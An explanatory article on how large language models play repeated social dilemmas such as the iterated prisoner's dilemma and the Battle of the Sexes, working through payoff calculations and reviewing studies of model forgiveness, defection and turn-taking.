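# How language-model agents play repeated social dilemmas, and whether their strategies pay

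## What is an iterated social dilemma, and when does a strategy pay?

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate than if none do. A "game" here is any situation in which each party's outcome depends on the others' choices, so social dilemmas include price wars and shared fisheries as well as laboratory exercises. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, which has two players with two moves each. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play repeatedly, and each can see and respond to the other's past moves.

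Since 2023, researchers have entered large language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to continue the text they are given) in contests like the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod began running around 1980. Companies now use these models to build agents, which are software that buys, books or bargains for a person or organisation, called the agent's principal. An agent may meet the same counterpart many times, and a repeated game is an inexpensive way to measure how it treats that counterpart and what it earns.

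### One round, or a known number of rounds

In each round both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. A player receives T (temptation) for defecting on a cooperator, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector. The classic values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) used these values in tournaments with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

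| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A defects | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Suppose the game lasts one round. If B cooperates, A earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is A's dominant move, meaning that it earns A more whatever B does. The same is true for B, but if both defect, each earns 1 point instead of the 3 they would earn if both cooperated. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language models, uses smaller payoffs (3, 2, 1 and 0). With these payoffs, a player who cooperates gives up one point and gives the other player two.

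Repetition alone does not solve the problem. In a ten-round match whose length both players know, nobody can respond to a move made in round ten, so both defect there as they would in a one-round game. Nothing in round nine can then change round ten, so both defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning holds for every earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, applies to any match with a known upper limit on its length.

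The argument assumes that each player expects the other to reason this way to the end. Against an opponent who cooperates until the other player defects, and then defects for the rest of the match, a player who defects from the start earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points in ten rounds. A player who cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32. In the best-known experiment in the field, *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues told GPT-4 and other models of its generation that each match would last ten rounds. Constant defection is the equilibrium of that game, meaning that neither player gains by departing from it alone, but other strategies earn more against many opponents.

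### When nobody knows which round is the last

Experimenters can avoid backward induction by ending the match at random. After each round, the match continues with probability δ (the continuation probability) or ends with probability 1 − δ (the termination probability). The higher δ is, the more weight the expected later rounds have in the present choice. This weight is called the shadow of the future.

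How long must the shadow be? Suppose both players follow grim trigger: cooperate until the opponent defects once, then defect for the rest of the match. The next round takes place with probability δ, the one after it with probability δ², and so on. A player who keeps cooperating can expect

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A player who defects now collects T once. The opponent then defects in every later round, the best reply to that is to defect too, and the total comes to

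T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good when R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the classic payoffs, the threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments with termination chances of 10%, 25% and 75%. The corresponding chances of another round are 0.9 and 0.75, which are above the threshold, and 0.25, which is below it.

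| Termination chance | δ | Expected rounds | Keep cooperating | Defect now | Can cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 10 | 30 points | 14 points | Yes |
| 25% | 0.75 | 4 | 12 points | 8 points | Yes |
| 75% | 0.25 | 1.33 | 4 points | 5.33 points | No |

No harsher threat could sustain steady cooperation in the last row, because a player who always defects gets at least P every round. Threats milder than grim trigger need a higher δ. Against tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, a player can defect once, accept S for one round and return to mutual cooperation. This earns less than cooperating throughout only if R + δR exceeds T + δS, which with these payoffs requires a δ above two thirds. Tit-for-tat can therefore still sustain cooperation at a 25% termination chance, but by a smaller margin than grim trigger.

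A δ above the threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Tewolde and colleagues prove more generally that grim trigger can sustain any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the single round, provided δ is high enough. They add that constant defection by everyone remains an equilibrium. Their experiments set δ at 0.8 and show each model only the last three rounds, so a player can punish a defection only while it is among those three. Even so, a defector in their prisoner's dilemma gains one point immediately but stands to lose at least 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points over the next three rounds.

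In practice, researchers limit the length of matches. Payne and Alloui-Cros capped matches at 30 rounds, which about 4.7% of matches reach when the chance of termination is 10%. A player who knew of the cap could reason backwards from it, but the paper's list of what the prompt disclosed includes only the termination probability, not the cap. Tewolde and colleagues ran every match for 15 rounds and gave later rounds less weight in the score, based on the chance that each would take place. This keeps random differences in match length from affecting the comparison.

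### Fixed strategies and the response profile

Many experiments set language models against simple hand-written programs, because such a program follows the same rule whichever model it meets. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses thirteen of them in its cooperation games. Five matter most here:

- Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.
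- Generous tit-for-tat does the same but lets some defections pass, commonly one in ten.
- Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects for the rest of the match.
- Win-stay lose-shift cooperates first, repeats its last move after earning T or R, and switches after earning P or S.
- Always-defect defects in every round.

A response profile gives the probability that a player cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. The player's own move usually comes first in the notation, so CD means "I cooperated and the other defected".

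| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always-defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers estimate these numbers for a language model by counting how often it was in each state and how often it then cooperated. Payne and Alloui-Cros call the result a "strategic fingerprint". The cooperation rate after CD measures forgiveness. The rate after DC shows whether a player makes amends or keeps exploiting a partner that has not yet retaliated.

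The four numbers in a strategy's profile omit some information, most importantly the opening move. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects first and then copies the other player's previous move, so it has the same profile as tit-for-tat. Yet two copies of it earn 1 point each per round for the whole match, while two copies of tit-for-tat earn 3. Estimating a profile also requires enough visits to each state. For example, a model that never defects provides no data on what it would do after DC or DD.

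The other recurring game in this research is a coordination game traditionally called the Battle of the Sexes. Two players score only if they pick the same option, and each prefers a different one. In the version that Akata and colleagues use, a match gives 10 points to the player who prefers that option and 7 to the other, and a mismatch gives both players nothing. A pair that alternates between the two options therefore averages 8.5 points each per round.

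### How a language model becomes a player

A language model in these experiments remembers nothing from earlier requests, so the experimenter has to include the history of the match in each prompt. Akata and colleagues first turn the payoff table into sentences ("If you choose Option J and the other player chooses Option F…"), using neutral letters in place of "cooperate" and "defect" so that the labels give no hint. Each round, they send both models these rules and a list of the earlier rounds, and ask which option to choose. Neither model sees the other's current answer. A program then reads the two answers, works out the points, adds the round to both histories and sends the longer prompts for the next round. The models' weights don't change during the match, so a model can learn about its opponent only from the history in its prompt.

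Experimenters differ in how they fill in this scheme. Three designs show the range.

| Choice | Akata and colleagues | Payne and Alloui-Cros | Tewolde and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | None in the basic prompt | Maximise total score | Maximise total points |
| End of the match | Known, ten rounds | 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round | 80% chance of another round |
| Memory | All earlier rounds | Up to 20 earlier moves | Last three rounds |
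| Reasoning before the move | None, a one-token answer | A written rationale | Step-by-step reasoning, except in one setup |
| Opponents | Models, fixed strategies, people | Models and fixed strategies | Models |

Each row can change the result. A model told to maximise its own points has a reason to cooperate only where cooperation brings points. If the prompt states no goal, a cooperative move might come from calculation or from a general habit of agreeableness, and the move alone doesn't show which. A one-token answer (a token is a word or a piece of one) leaves no room to write out a comparison like the one behind the 0.5 threshold. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, models state a percentage for each option and a program draws the move from those percentages, because language models are bad at choosing at random even when their strategy calls for it.

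*Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that changing how much of the game's history was in the prompt could reverse a model's behaviour. In one of its tests, Llama 2, a model that Meta released in 2023, turned to steady defection within five to ten rounds. It kept defecting when the prompt included only the last ten rounds, but when the prompt included the whole history, it gradually returned to cooperation and cooperated fully from about the fiftieth round. Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 showed no such effect, so the amount of history that suits one model may not suit another.

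### Four meanings of "pays"

A strategy can pay in four senses: the agent earns a high total, it outscores its opponent, its strategy spreads in a population where the successful multiply, or the pair earns a high joint total. A strategy can do well by one of these measures and badly by another. Each row of the table shows what one strategy earns when four of the fixed strategies play each other once, in ten-round matches with the classic payoffs.

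| | Against tit-for-tat | Against grim trigger | Against win-stay lose-shift | Against always-defect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | – | 30 | 30 | 9 | 69 |
| Grim trigger | 30 | – | 30 | 9 | 69 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 30 | 30 | – | 5 | 65 |
| Always-defect | 14 | 14 | 30 | – | 58 |

Always-defect wins all three of its matches, by 14 to 9, 14 to 9 and 30 to 5. It cannot lose a match, because in every round it either gets the same payoff as its opponent or gets T while its opponent gets S. It still finishes last, because the other three strategies score enough against each other to end up ahead of it.

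A strategy's ranking depends on which other strategies are playing. If a player who always cooperates joins, always-defect scores 50 points against it. That raises always-defect's total to 108 and puts it first, ahead of tit-for-tat and grim trigger at 99 each. The unconditional cooperator comes last with 90. If low scorers then drop out, the unconditional cooperator goes first, and always-defect falls back to last place. A good average against one mix of opponents is therefore weak evidence of how a strategy will do against the next.

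The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes evolutionary versions of the game, in which players with higher payoffs reproduce faster. Experimenters imitate this with update rules such as replicator dynamics, under which strategies that earn more than the average grow as a share of the population. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament with a 75% termination chance, Google's gemini-2.5-flash averaged 2.207 points a move and OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini 2.171, a gap of under 2%. Yet the Google model grew from 2 of the 24 places to 16, while the OpenAI model had disappeared by the third of five phases. Growth depended on how a model's score compared with the average in each phase. The two models' overall averages also cover different periods, because gpt-4o-mini earned its points early, while there were still cooperators to meet, and gemini-2.5-flash's later moves include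 many against other defectors at 1 point each.

Judging strategies by the players' joint total can give a different result from judging them by who wins the match. Akata and colleagues used payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0 for T, R, P and S. Over ten rounds, always-defect beat GPT-4 by 55 points to 45, for a joint total of 100. Two copies of GPT-4 earned 80 each, for a joint total of 160. Always-defect won its match but scored 25 points fewer than each of the cooperating copies.

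When a principal has an agent on only one side of the game, the agent's own total is usually what matters. A buyer who deals with the same supplier every month gains nothing from the supplier's losses in themselves, and outscoring the supplier is useful only if there is a prize for ranking higher. An organisation with agents on both sides should look at the joint total. Growth under selection matters to a principal indirectly. If users drop the models that earn little and copy those that earn more, this growth determines which opponents the agent will meet later.

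## Do language models forgive a defection?

Forgiveness can mean two things in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In immediate forgiveness, a player cooperates in the round right after the other player defects. In reconciliation, a player retaliates first and returns to cooperation once the other player has done so. Tit-for-tat never forgives immediately but always reconciles, while grim trigger does neither.

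The best-known finding on this question is that GPT-4 did not forgive a defection. Akata and colleagues reported it in a 2023 preprint that covered three OpenAI models. The version published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2025 covers five models: GPT-4, OpenAI's older text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2 70B.

### An opponent that defects once

In these ten-round matches, with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0, the models played each other and three scripted opponents. One always cooperated, one always defected, and one defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. Akata and colleagues added the one-time defector to see whether a model would start cooperating with it again.

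GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the next nine. The published defection rates and scores show how the other models played against the same opponent.

| Model | Defections in ten rounds | Model's score | One-time defector's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0 | 72 | 82 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0 | 72 | 82 |
| text-davinci-003 | 1 | 74 | 74 |
| Claude 2 | 8 | 88 | 18 |
| GPT-4 | 9 | 90 | 10 |

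Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 never defected against any opponent. They cooperated for ten rounds with the opponent that always defected, and earned nothing. Their cooperation in this table is weak evidence of forgiveness, because they would have cooperated whatever the opponent did. The single defection by text-davinci-003 resembles tit-for-tat, but the same model defected nine times out of ten against the opponent that always cooperated.

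Akata and colleagues then checked whether the wording of the prompt had caused GPT-4's result. They shuffled the order of the options, changed the letters that labelled them, and paid in dollars or coins instead of points. They also tried two cover stories, an explicit goal, longer matches and payoffs described in words. Across the combinations of letters and currencies, the rate of joint cooperation stayed at or below 10% in all but two cases, both using coins. The models ran at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable answer, so varying the prompt provided more evidence than repeating an identical match, which would have added little.

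To test whether GPT-4 had failed to notice that the opponent was cooperating again, the researchers told it in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 then defected in every round, including the first. That earns 5 + 9 × 10 = 95 points, the highest possible score against this opponent.

In the preprint, GPT-4 did cooperate again from the third round when Akata and colleagues told it that the other player can sometimes make mistakes. They took the idea from experiments by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in which people forgave more readily when they knew that the other player's moves could be mistakes.

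### What the grudge earned

Akata and colleagues call GPT-4 "particularly unforgiving and selfish", but its behaviour maximised its own score. The scripted opponent cooperated from round two whatever GPT-4 did, so each defection gained two points more than cooperating and drew no retaliation. After the lost first round, a player that defects for the rest of the match collects T nine times, for 90 points. A player that forgives immediately collects R nine times, for 72, and one that retaliates once and then cooperates gets 10 + 8 × 8 = 74.

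The result changes if the partner can retaliate. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat but accidentally defects in round one. A model that responds by defecting in every later round gets 10 in round two, when the partner copies the model's opening cooperation, and 5 in each of the last eight rounds, for a total of 50. A model that forgives immediately still earns 72.

| Response to the first-round defection | Against the scripted one-time defector | Against tit-for-tat after an accident |
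|---|---|---|
| Cooperate from round two | 72 | 72 |
| Defect in round two, then always cooperate | 74 | 66 |
| Play tit-for-tat | 74 | 50 |
| Defect in every later round | 90 | 50 |

Tit-for-tat earns no more than permanent defection in the right-hand column. The two players copy each other's defections in turn, so the model's payoffs run 0, 10, 0, 10 until the match ends. Defecting once and then cooperating regardless breaks this cycle but loses one more round. GPT-4 did this against the scripted opponent when it had been told that mistakes were possible. This response earns 16 points less than permanent defection against the scripted opponent and 16 points more against the partner that retaliates.

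The experiment therefore could not show what an unforgiving agent loses, because the opponent that tested for forgiveness could not punish. If a player knows it faces one of these two opponents but not which, permanent defection beats immediate forgiveness only if the chance of meeting the scripted opponent, q, satisfies 90q + 50(1 − q) > 72, or q > 55%.

In practice, an agent may also face an opponent that will keep defecting. It can offer one forgiving move and give up if the opponent defects again. Making the offer earns 40 points instead of 45 against always-defect, and 72 instead of 50 against the tit-for-tat partner. If those are the only two possibilities, the offer raises the agent's expected score whenever the chance that an accident caused the defection is above 5 in 27, or about 19%.

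How likely is it that a given defection was an accident? Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, treat the question as one of probability. In their model, each intended move flips into the other one with probability ε. If a player's prior belief that the opponent meant to cooperate is p, Bayes' rule puts the chance that an observed defection was accidental at

pε / (pε + (1 − p)(1 − ε)).

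The probability that the defection was an error is above one half only when p is greater than 1 − ε. With 5% errors and a prior belief of 90%, it is 32%. The defection was probably deliberate, but a forgiving move would still be worthwhile in the ten-round match described above, because 32% is well above the 19% needed.

Mahadew and Shock also simulated two learning players, neither of them a language model. One estimates its opponent's intentions, and the other takes each move at face value. Against tit-for-tat, the intention-estimating player earned more until the error rate reached 25%, when the two earned the same. Against win-stay lose-shift, which a defector can exploit, it earned slightly less because its generous assumptions made it slower to exploit its opponent. When two copies of the intention-estimating player met, cooperation fell to about 25% as the error rate rose from 10%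 to 15%, because each copy's retaliation made the other more confident that its opponent was hostile.

### Did GPT-4 calculate?

Constant defection is the equilibrium of a match with a known end, as Akata and colleagues point out, but GPT-4's other matches count against reading its grudge as strategic skill. A player that reasons backwards from round ten defects from round one, and GPT-4 opened with cooperation. Against the opponent that always cooperated, it never defected and earned 80 points, where constant defection earns 100. It cooperated even in the last round, when defecting would have earned two more points without risking retaliation.

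Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 did not adjust its play in the last round or in response to different continuation probabilities. With their payoffs, the grim-trigger threshold for cooperation is a continuation probability of (10 − 8) / (10 − 5) = 0.4, so a player that weighed the future would have behaved differently above and below that value. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may lack any mechanism for backward induction or long-term planning.

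GPT-4's play was closer to grim trigger, with one small departure evident in the published scores. In a match against Claude 2, GPT-4 cooperated in three rounds and earned 43 points, which is possible only if Claude 2 defected in two of those three. GPT-4 therefore cooperated at least once after Claude 2 had defected.

With this rule, GPT-4 scored a total of 581 points against the eight opponents in Akata and colleagues' chart. They write that it generally played better than the other agents, and its total is above the others' average of 490, but Claude 2 scored 631 and always-defect scored 640. Claude 2 defected in eight or nine rounds of every match. It scored 98 points against each of the three opponents that never defected, while GPT-4 cooperated with them and scored 80. Having three opponents out of eight that never retaliate strongly favours defectors.

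Some newer models change how they play in the last round of a match. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its ninth rounds but in none of its tenth rounds.

### Opponents that ignore the model's moves

*Nicer Than Humans*, a 2024 preprint published in conference proceedings in 2025, reached a more favorable conclusion. Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo played 100-round matches with the classic payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each opponent cooperated with a fixed probability in every round, whatever the model did. The researchers varied that probability from 0 to 1 and ran 100 matches at each value. The models knew the number of rounds and were told to get as many points as possible in the long run.

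The researchers first checked that the models understood their prompts, since an experimenter could otherwise mistake an arithmetic error for a social preference. In every round of three 100-round matches, they asked each model about the rules (such as the lowest payoff in a round), the history (such as a player's move in round five) and the running totals. Accuracy was mostly between 80% and 100%. Llama 2 had done badly on the totals until the researchers printed them in the prompt.

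The three models then responded to hostility in different ways:

- Llama 2 almost never cooperated while the opponent cooperated in up to 40% of rounds. Its cooperation rose steeply when the opponent's rate reached 60% to 70%. Once the opponent defected in fewer than about 30% of rounds, Llama 2 played much like an unconditional cooperator.
- GPT-3.5 changed more gradually. It cooperated in 20% to 40% of rounds against opponents that mostly defected, and it did not reach full cooperation even with an opponent that never defected.
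- Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds against every opponent that sometimes defected, and in nearly all rounds against the one that never did.

Llama 3's pattern is consistent with grim trigger. An opponent that cooperates nine times in ten first defects in round ten on average, so a grim-trigger player would cooperate in about ten of 100 rounds. A statistical comparison with known strategies also matched Llama 3 to grim trigger at every level of hostility. Llama 3 therefore behaved much like GPT-4, and part of the apparent disagreement between the two studies comes from differences between models.

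Forgiveness lowered a model's score in this experiment too, because the opponent's next move did not depend on the model's and cooperating could not encourage later cooperation. Against an opponent that cooperates in 70% of rounds, a cooperative move brings 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 points on average, while a defection brings 5 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.3 = 3.8. Over 100 rounds, a player that always cooperates scores about 170 points less than one that always defects. Llama 3's unforgiving play was therefore nearly optimal for the goal in its instructions, and Llama 2 forgave too often.

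The random opponents also make the study's measure of forgiveness hard to interpret. The study treats an opponent's cooperative move after a defection as an attempt to make peace, and measures how often the model accepts. But these opponents moved at random, so a model that ignored a cooperative move was not rejecting a peace offer.

### Why the two studies disagree

In both studies, Llama 2 70B played against an opponent that always defected. It cooperated for all ten rounds in Akata and colleagues' experiment, but in *Nicer Than Humans* it switched to steady defection within five to ten rounds. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the studies' designs.

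Match length could explain the difference between the studies. In the longer matches, Llama 2's behaviour finished changing at about round ten, which is when a ten-round match ends. The stated goal could also matter, since only *Nicer Than Humans* gave the models one in its basic prompt. One study labelled the options with neutral letters and the other called them "Cooperate" and "Defect", names that may lead the model to draw on text about the prisoner's dilemma in its training data. The models in *Nicer Than Humans* also wrote a reason for each move, but the required format put the move first, so the written reason could not have influenced it.

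Temperature is a less likely cause. Akata and colleagues used a temperature of 0, while *Nicer Than Humans* used 0.7, which adds some randomness to the answers. But *Nicer Than Humans* also tested Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 at 0.1 and 1.0, and the temperature made little difference to how cooperation rose with the opponent's friendliness.

The two studies differed most in the opponents they used. Akata and colleagues tested how models react to a single defection, while *Nicer Than Humans* tested how they react to a rate of defection. Suppose a player cooperates whenever its opponent has defected in fewer than 30% of the rounds so far. If the opponent defects only in the first round, its defection rate is 100% after that round, 50% after the second, 33% after the third and 25% after the fourth. The player would therefore defect in rounds two to four and cooperate from round five on. The same rule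 would look slow to forgive in the first study and generous in the second. Neither study varied the differences between the two designs one at a time, so the contribution of each is unknown.

### Comparisons with people

The claim that some models are nicer than humans depends on earlier experiments in which people played each other. Opponents could retaliate, and players often did not know whether there would be another round. When another round was unlikely and the temptation to defect was large, 70% to 90% of the strategies people used resembled always-defect. When another round was more likely and the temptation was smaller, more people played like tit-for-tat. The models in *Nicer Than Humans* played matches of known length against opponents that did not react to their moves. People might have behaved differently under those conditions.

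Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, made a closer comparison by recreating a large human experiment in which participants played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. They used a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each, and a network of 604 players with between two and sixteen neighbours. Each round, a player made one choice that applied to all its neighbours. It earned 7 points from each neighbour when both cooperated, 10 when it defected while the neighbour cooperated, and nothing when the neighbour defected. The researchers called the options green and brown to make models less likely to recognise the game.

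Nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, first played on the grid. Their cooperation rates differed widely, and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B cooperated the most. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used Meta's Llama 4 for the detailed comparison because it came closest to the human average, so its overall resemblance to people is partly a result of how they selected it.

As in the human groups, cooperation among the Llama 4 agents fell early and then settled, and the shape of the network had little effect on its level. The average cooperation rate on the grid was 29%, compared with 37% for people. The agents also differed much less from one another than people did. The standard deviation of their cooperation rates on the grid was 7 percentage points, compared with 17 for the human players.

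The rules behind individual choices differed more. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues measured how often a player cooperated after seeing a given share of its neighbours cooperate. Among players on the grid that had just cooperated, Llama 4 and people typically differed by about 40 percentage points. Among players that had just defected, the relation between neighbours' cooperation and the player's next move was the opposite of that in people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random narrowed the first gap to about 26 points.

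A human-like cooperation rate is thus poor evidence that a model responds to defection as people do. Players in the network game also cannot punish one neighbour and forgive another, so the game leaves out the choice that matters most between two partners. A business that used simulated agents to predict how its customers would react to a broken promise would need to test that reaction directly.

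### Tests on models of 2026

Researchers have measured forgiveness in many models newer than GPT-4, but seldom with an opponent designed to test it. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 4.5% of the rounds that followed an opponent's defection, Gemini 3 Pro in 2.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash in 0.3%. These rates measure immediate forgiveness, on which tit-for-tat would score zero, so a model with a low rate may still reconcile readily once its opponent cooperates again.

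The rates also combine all opponents. A ten-round match against always-defect contains nine rounds that follow a defection, while a match against a one-time defector would contain one. Persistent defectors therefore count heavily in the rates, and refusing to cooperate with them is sensible. According to the paper, Anthropic's models forgive enough to avoid getting locked into mutual defection after a single lapse. That seems optimistic for a short match, since at 4.5% a round, the chance of at least one forgiving move in nine rounds is 1 − 0.955⁹, or about 34%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro also played each combination of game and opponent only once.

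A test in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) comes closer to reconciliation. Two firms choose how much to produce, and each firm's output lowers the price for both. Under the paper's profit function, their combined profit is highest at 3.75 units each, while the one-round equilibrium is 5 each. In round six, the experimenters made the opponent produce 5.625, the most profitable reply to 3.75, and the language-model agent responded with 5. In round seven, they cut the opponent's output to 2.5, and the agent went back to 3.75 rather than exploit the concession by producing 6.25.

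That opponent stopped defecting and also gave up some of its own share, while Akata and colleagues' one-time defector only returned to cooperation. The two tests therefore require different degrees of forgiveness.

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3, the newest group of models in a test of this kind, between August and October 2026. They told two copies of the same model how the previous round had supposedly gone, for instance that one had defected while the other cooperated. Each copy decided whether to apologise, saw what the other had decided, and chose its next move. Every scenario stood alone and ended with that move, so the experiment measured willingness to cooperate again but not what that willingness earned over a match.

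In a second version, a copy that apologised could also compensate the other. The game used penalties instead of points, and under the standard values a lone defector received 0 and its victim 10. If the defector took over 5 of those 10, both would have 5. When a copy of GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro defected, then apologised and compensated the other, both copies cooperated in the next round. Apologies with compensation did not lead to mutual cooperation between copies of Claude Opus 4.8 or Mistral Large 3. Each model played only against itself, so cooperation could have failed because the defector defected again or because the victim refused to forgive.

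The models' apologies were a poor guide to their next moves. Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even after both copies of the model had cooperated. Mistral Large 3 apologised after the other copy had exploited it, then went on defecting even when that copy cooperated.

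## Can they take turns and coordinate, with each other and with people?

Coordination games pose a different problem from the prisoner's dilemma, where a player has to resist the temptation to defect. Both players want to agree, but they earn nothing if they cannot settle on whose favourite option to pick. Akata and colleagues tested GPT-4 on one such game, the Battle of the Sexes, and found that it did not take turns even with a partner that alternated from the start.

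### What turn-taking earns

In the traditional story, player 1 prefers football and player 2 prefers ballet. Each player gets 10 points when both choose that player's favourite and 7 when both choose the other's. The totals over ten rounds are as follows.

| How the two play | Player 1 | Player 2 | Joint total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both alternate in step | 85 | 85 | 170 |
| Player 2 always yields | 100 | 70 | 170 |
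| Player 1 never yields, player 2 alternates | 50 | 35 | 85 |
| Both choose at random, in equilibrium | about 41 | about 41 | about 82 |
| Neither ever yields | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the random equilibrium, player 2 picks football with the probability q that makes player 1 indifferent between the two options. This requires 10q = 7(1 − q), so q is 7/17 and player 1 expects about 4.1 points (70/17) per round. The same calculation holds for player 2.

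Alternating earns the pair no more in total than having one player always yield, but it splits the payoff equally, which makes it easier for both players to accept. Akata and colleagues cite several experiments in which people playing this game often settled into taking turns.

Turn-taking also needs no threat of punishment. Once both players expect football in odd rounds and ballet in even ones, a player who departs from the schedule gets 0 instead of 10 or 7. This holds in every round, including the last, so backward induction does not undermine turn-taking the way it undermines cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma of known length.

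The hard part of taking turns is getting started. Akata and colleagues wrote a simple program that opens with the option the other player prefers and then alternates. When two copies played each other, they opened with different options and both switched every round, so they never chose the same one.

### Scores across six families of games

Before studying this game in detail, Akata and colleagues had five models play many two-player, two-option games from six families. They divided each player's points by what that player would have earned if both players had always chosen the options best for it.

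| Family | Main feature | Llama 2 | Claude 2 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win–win | One outcome is best for both | 0.915 | 0.878 | 0.988 | 0.972 | 0.992 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defecting tempts each player | 0.731 | 0.838 | 0.807 | 0.841 | 0.871 |
| Unfair | One player can always win | 0.641 | 0.812 | 0.683 | 0.833 | 0.836 |
| Cyclic | Play need never settle | 0.634 | 0.749 | 0.638 | 0.793 | 0.806 |
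| Biased | Both want to match, on different options | 0.632 | 0.794 | 0.629 | 0.761 | 0.798 |
| Second-best | Both gain by accepting their second choice | 0.486 | 0.735 | 0.473 | 0.692 | 0.763 |

Akata and colleagues conclude that the models do well in games that reward self-interest and worse in games that require coordination. GPT-4 scored 0.871 in the prisoner's dilemma family and 0.798 in biased games, which include the Battle of the Sexes, but this gap is weak support for their conclusion because good joint play scores differently in each family. Two players who alternate perfectly in the Battle of the Sexes score 0.85 each. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0, two steady cooperators score only 0.80 each, and a player can beat that only by defecting against a cooperator. In the standard second-best game, the highest payoff is 4 and the joint choice that suits both players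 yields 3, so sensible play scores 0.75 and low scores in that family are partly a product of the measure.

### GPT-4 and the alternating partner

The choices in individual matches are better evidence. Against the program that alternated between the two options, GPT-4 chose its preferred option in all ten rounds. Their choices matched in five rounds, so GPT-4 scored 50 points. It would have scored 85 if it had followed the program's pattern.

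Holding out can make sense, because a player whose partner gives in may earn ten points a round. But each mismatch before then loses the player ten points, and alternating gives up only 15 points over the whole match, so holding out beats alternating only if the partner gives in after a single mismatch. GPT-4 never adjusted, even though the program never gave in.

Akata and colleagues tested whether the prompt caused GPT-4's failure to alternate. Coordination stayed at 50% across all their combinations of option letters and currencies. GPT-4 also failed to alternate when they presented the game as a cooking competition or a collaborative project. When they shifted the payoffs step by step from favouring one option to favouring the other, GPT-4 switched to the other option and picked it every time instead of alternating.

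When the researchers asked GPT-4, as a player, to predict its partner's next move, it predicted correctly from round 5 onwards. When they showed it the same match as a game between two other players, it predicted correctly from round 3. GPT-4 had therefore detected its partner's pattern but failed to act on its predictions. If it had started following its partner in round 5, it would have finished with 71 points.

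GPT-4 was less consistently stubborn than this one match suggests. As player 1, it gave way in six rounds out of ten to an opponent that always chose ballet. As player 2, it faced four opponents that chose football in every round, and it matched them in 0, 0, 1 and 6 rounds. At temperature 0, GPT-4 should have played all four of those matches the same way, but commercial models can vary slightly even at that setting. The result of any single pairing is therefore weak evidence of how GPT-4 would play against such an opponent again.

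Models can also coordinate often by accident. Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 matched each other in every round because both always picked football, even when playing the player who prefers ballet. The example prompt labels football Option J and lists it first for both players. These two models also never defected in the prisoner's dilemma, where J stood for cooperation in the preprint's prompts. A habit of answering J would explain both results without any social preference.

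### Asking for a prediction before the move

GPT-4 could predict its partner's moves but did not use the predictions, so Akata and colleagues first asked it what the other player would do and then asked it to choose its own move based on its answer. They call this social chain-of-thought prompting, after chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. With the new prompt, GPT-4 began alternating with the program in round 5.

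The published match rates show how much the effect depended on the role and the opponent.

| GPT-4's role and opponent | Rounds matched, plain prompt | Rounds matched, prediction first |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1, against the alternating program | 50% | 80% |
| Player 2, against the alternating program | 50% | 30% |
| Player 1, against always-ballet | 60% | 90% |
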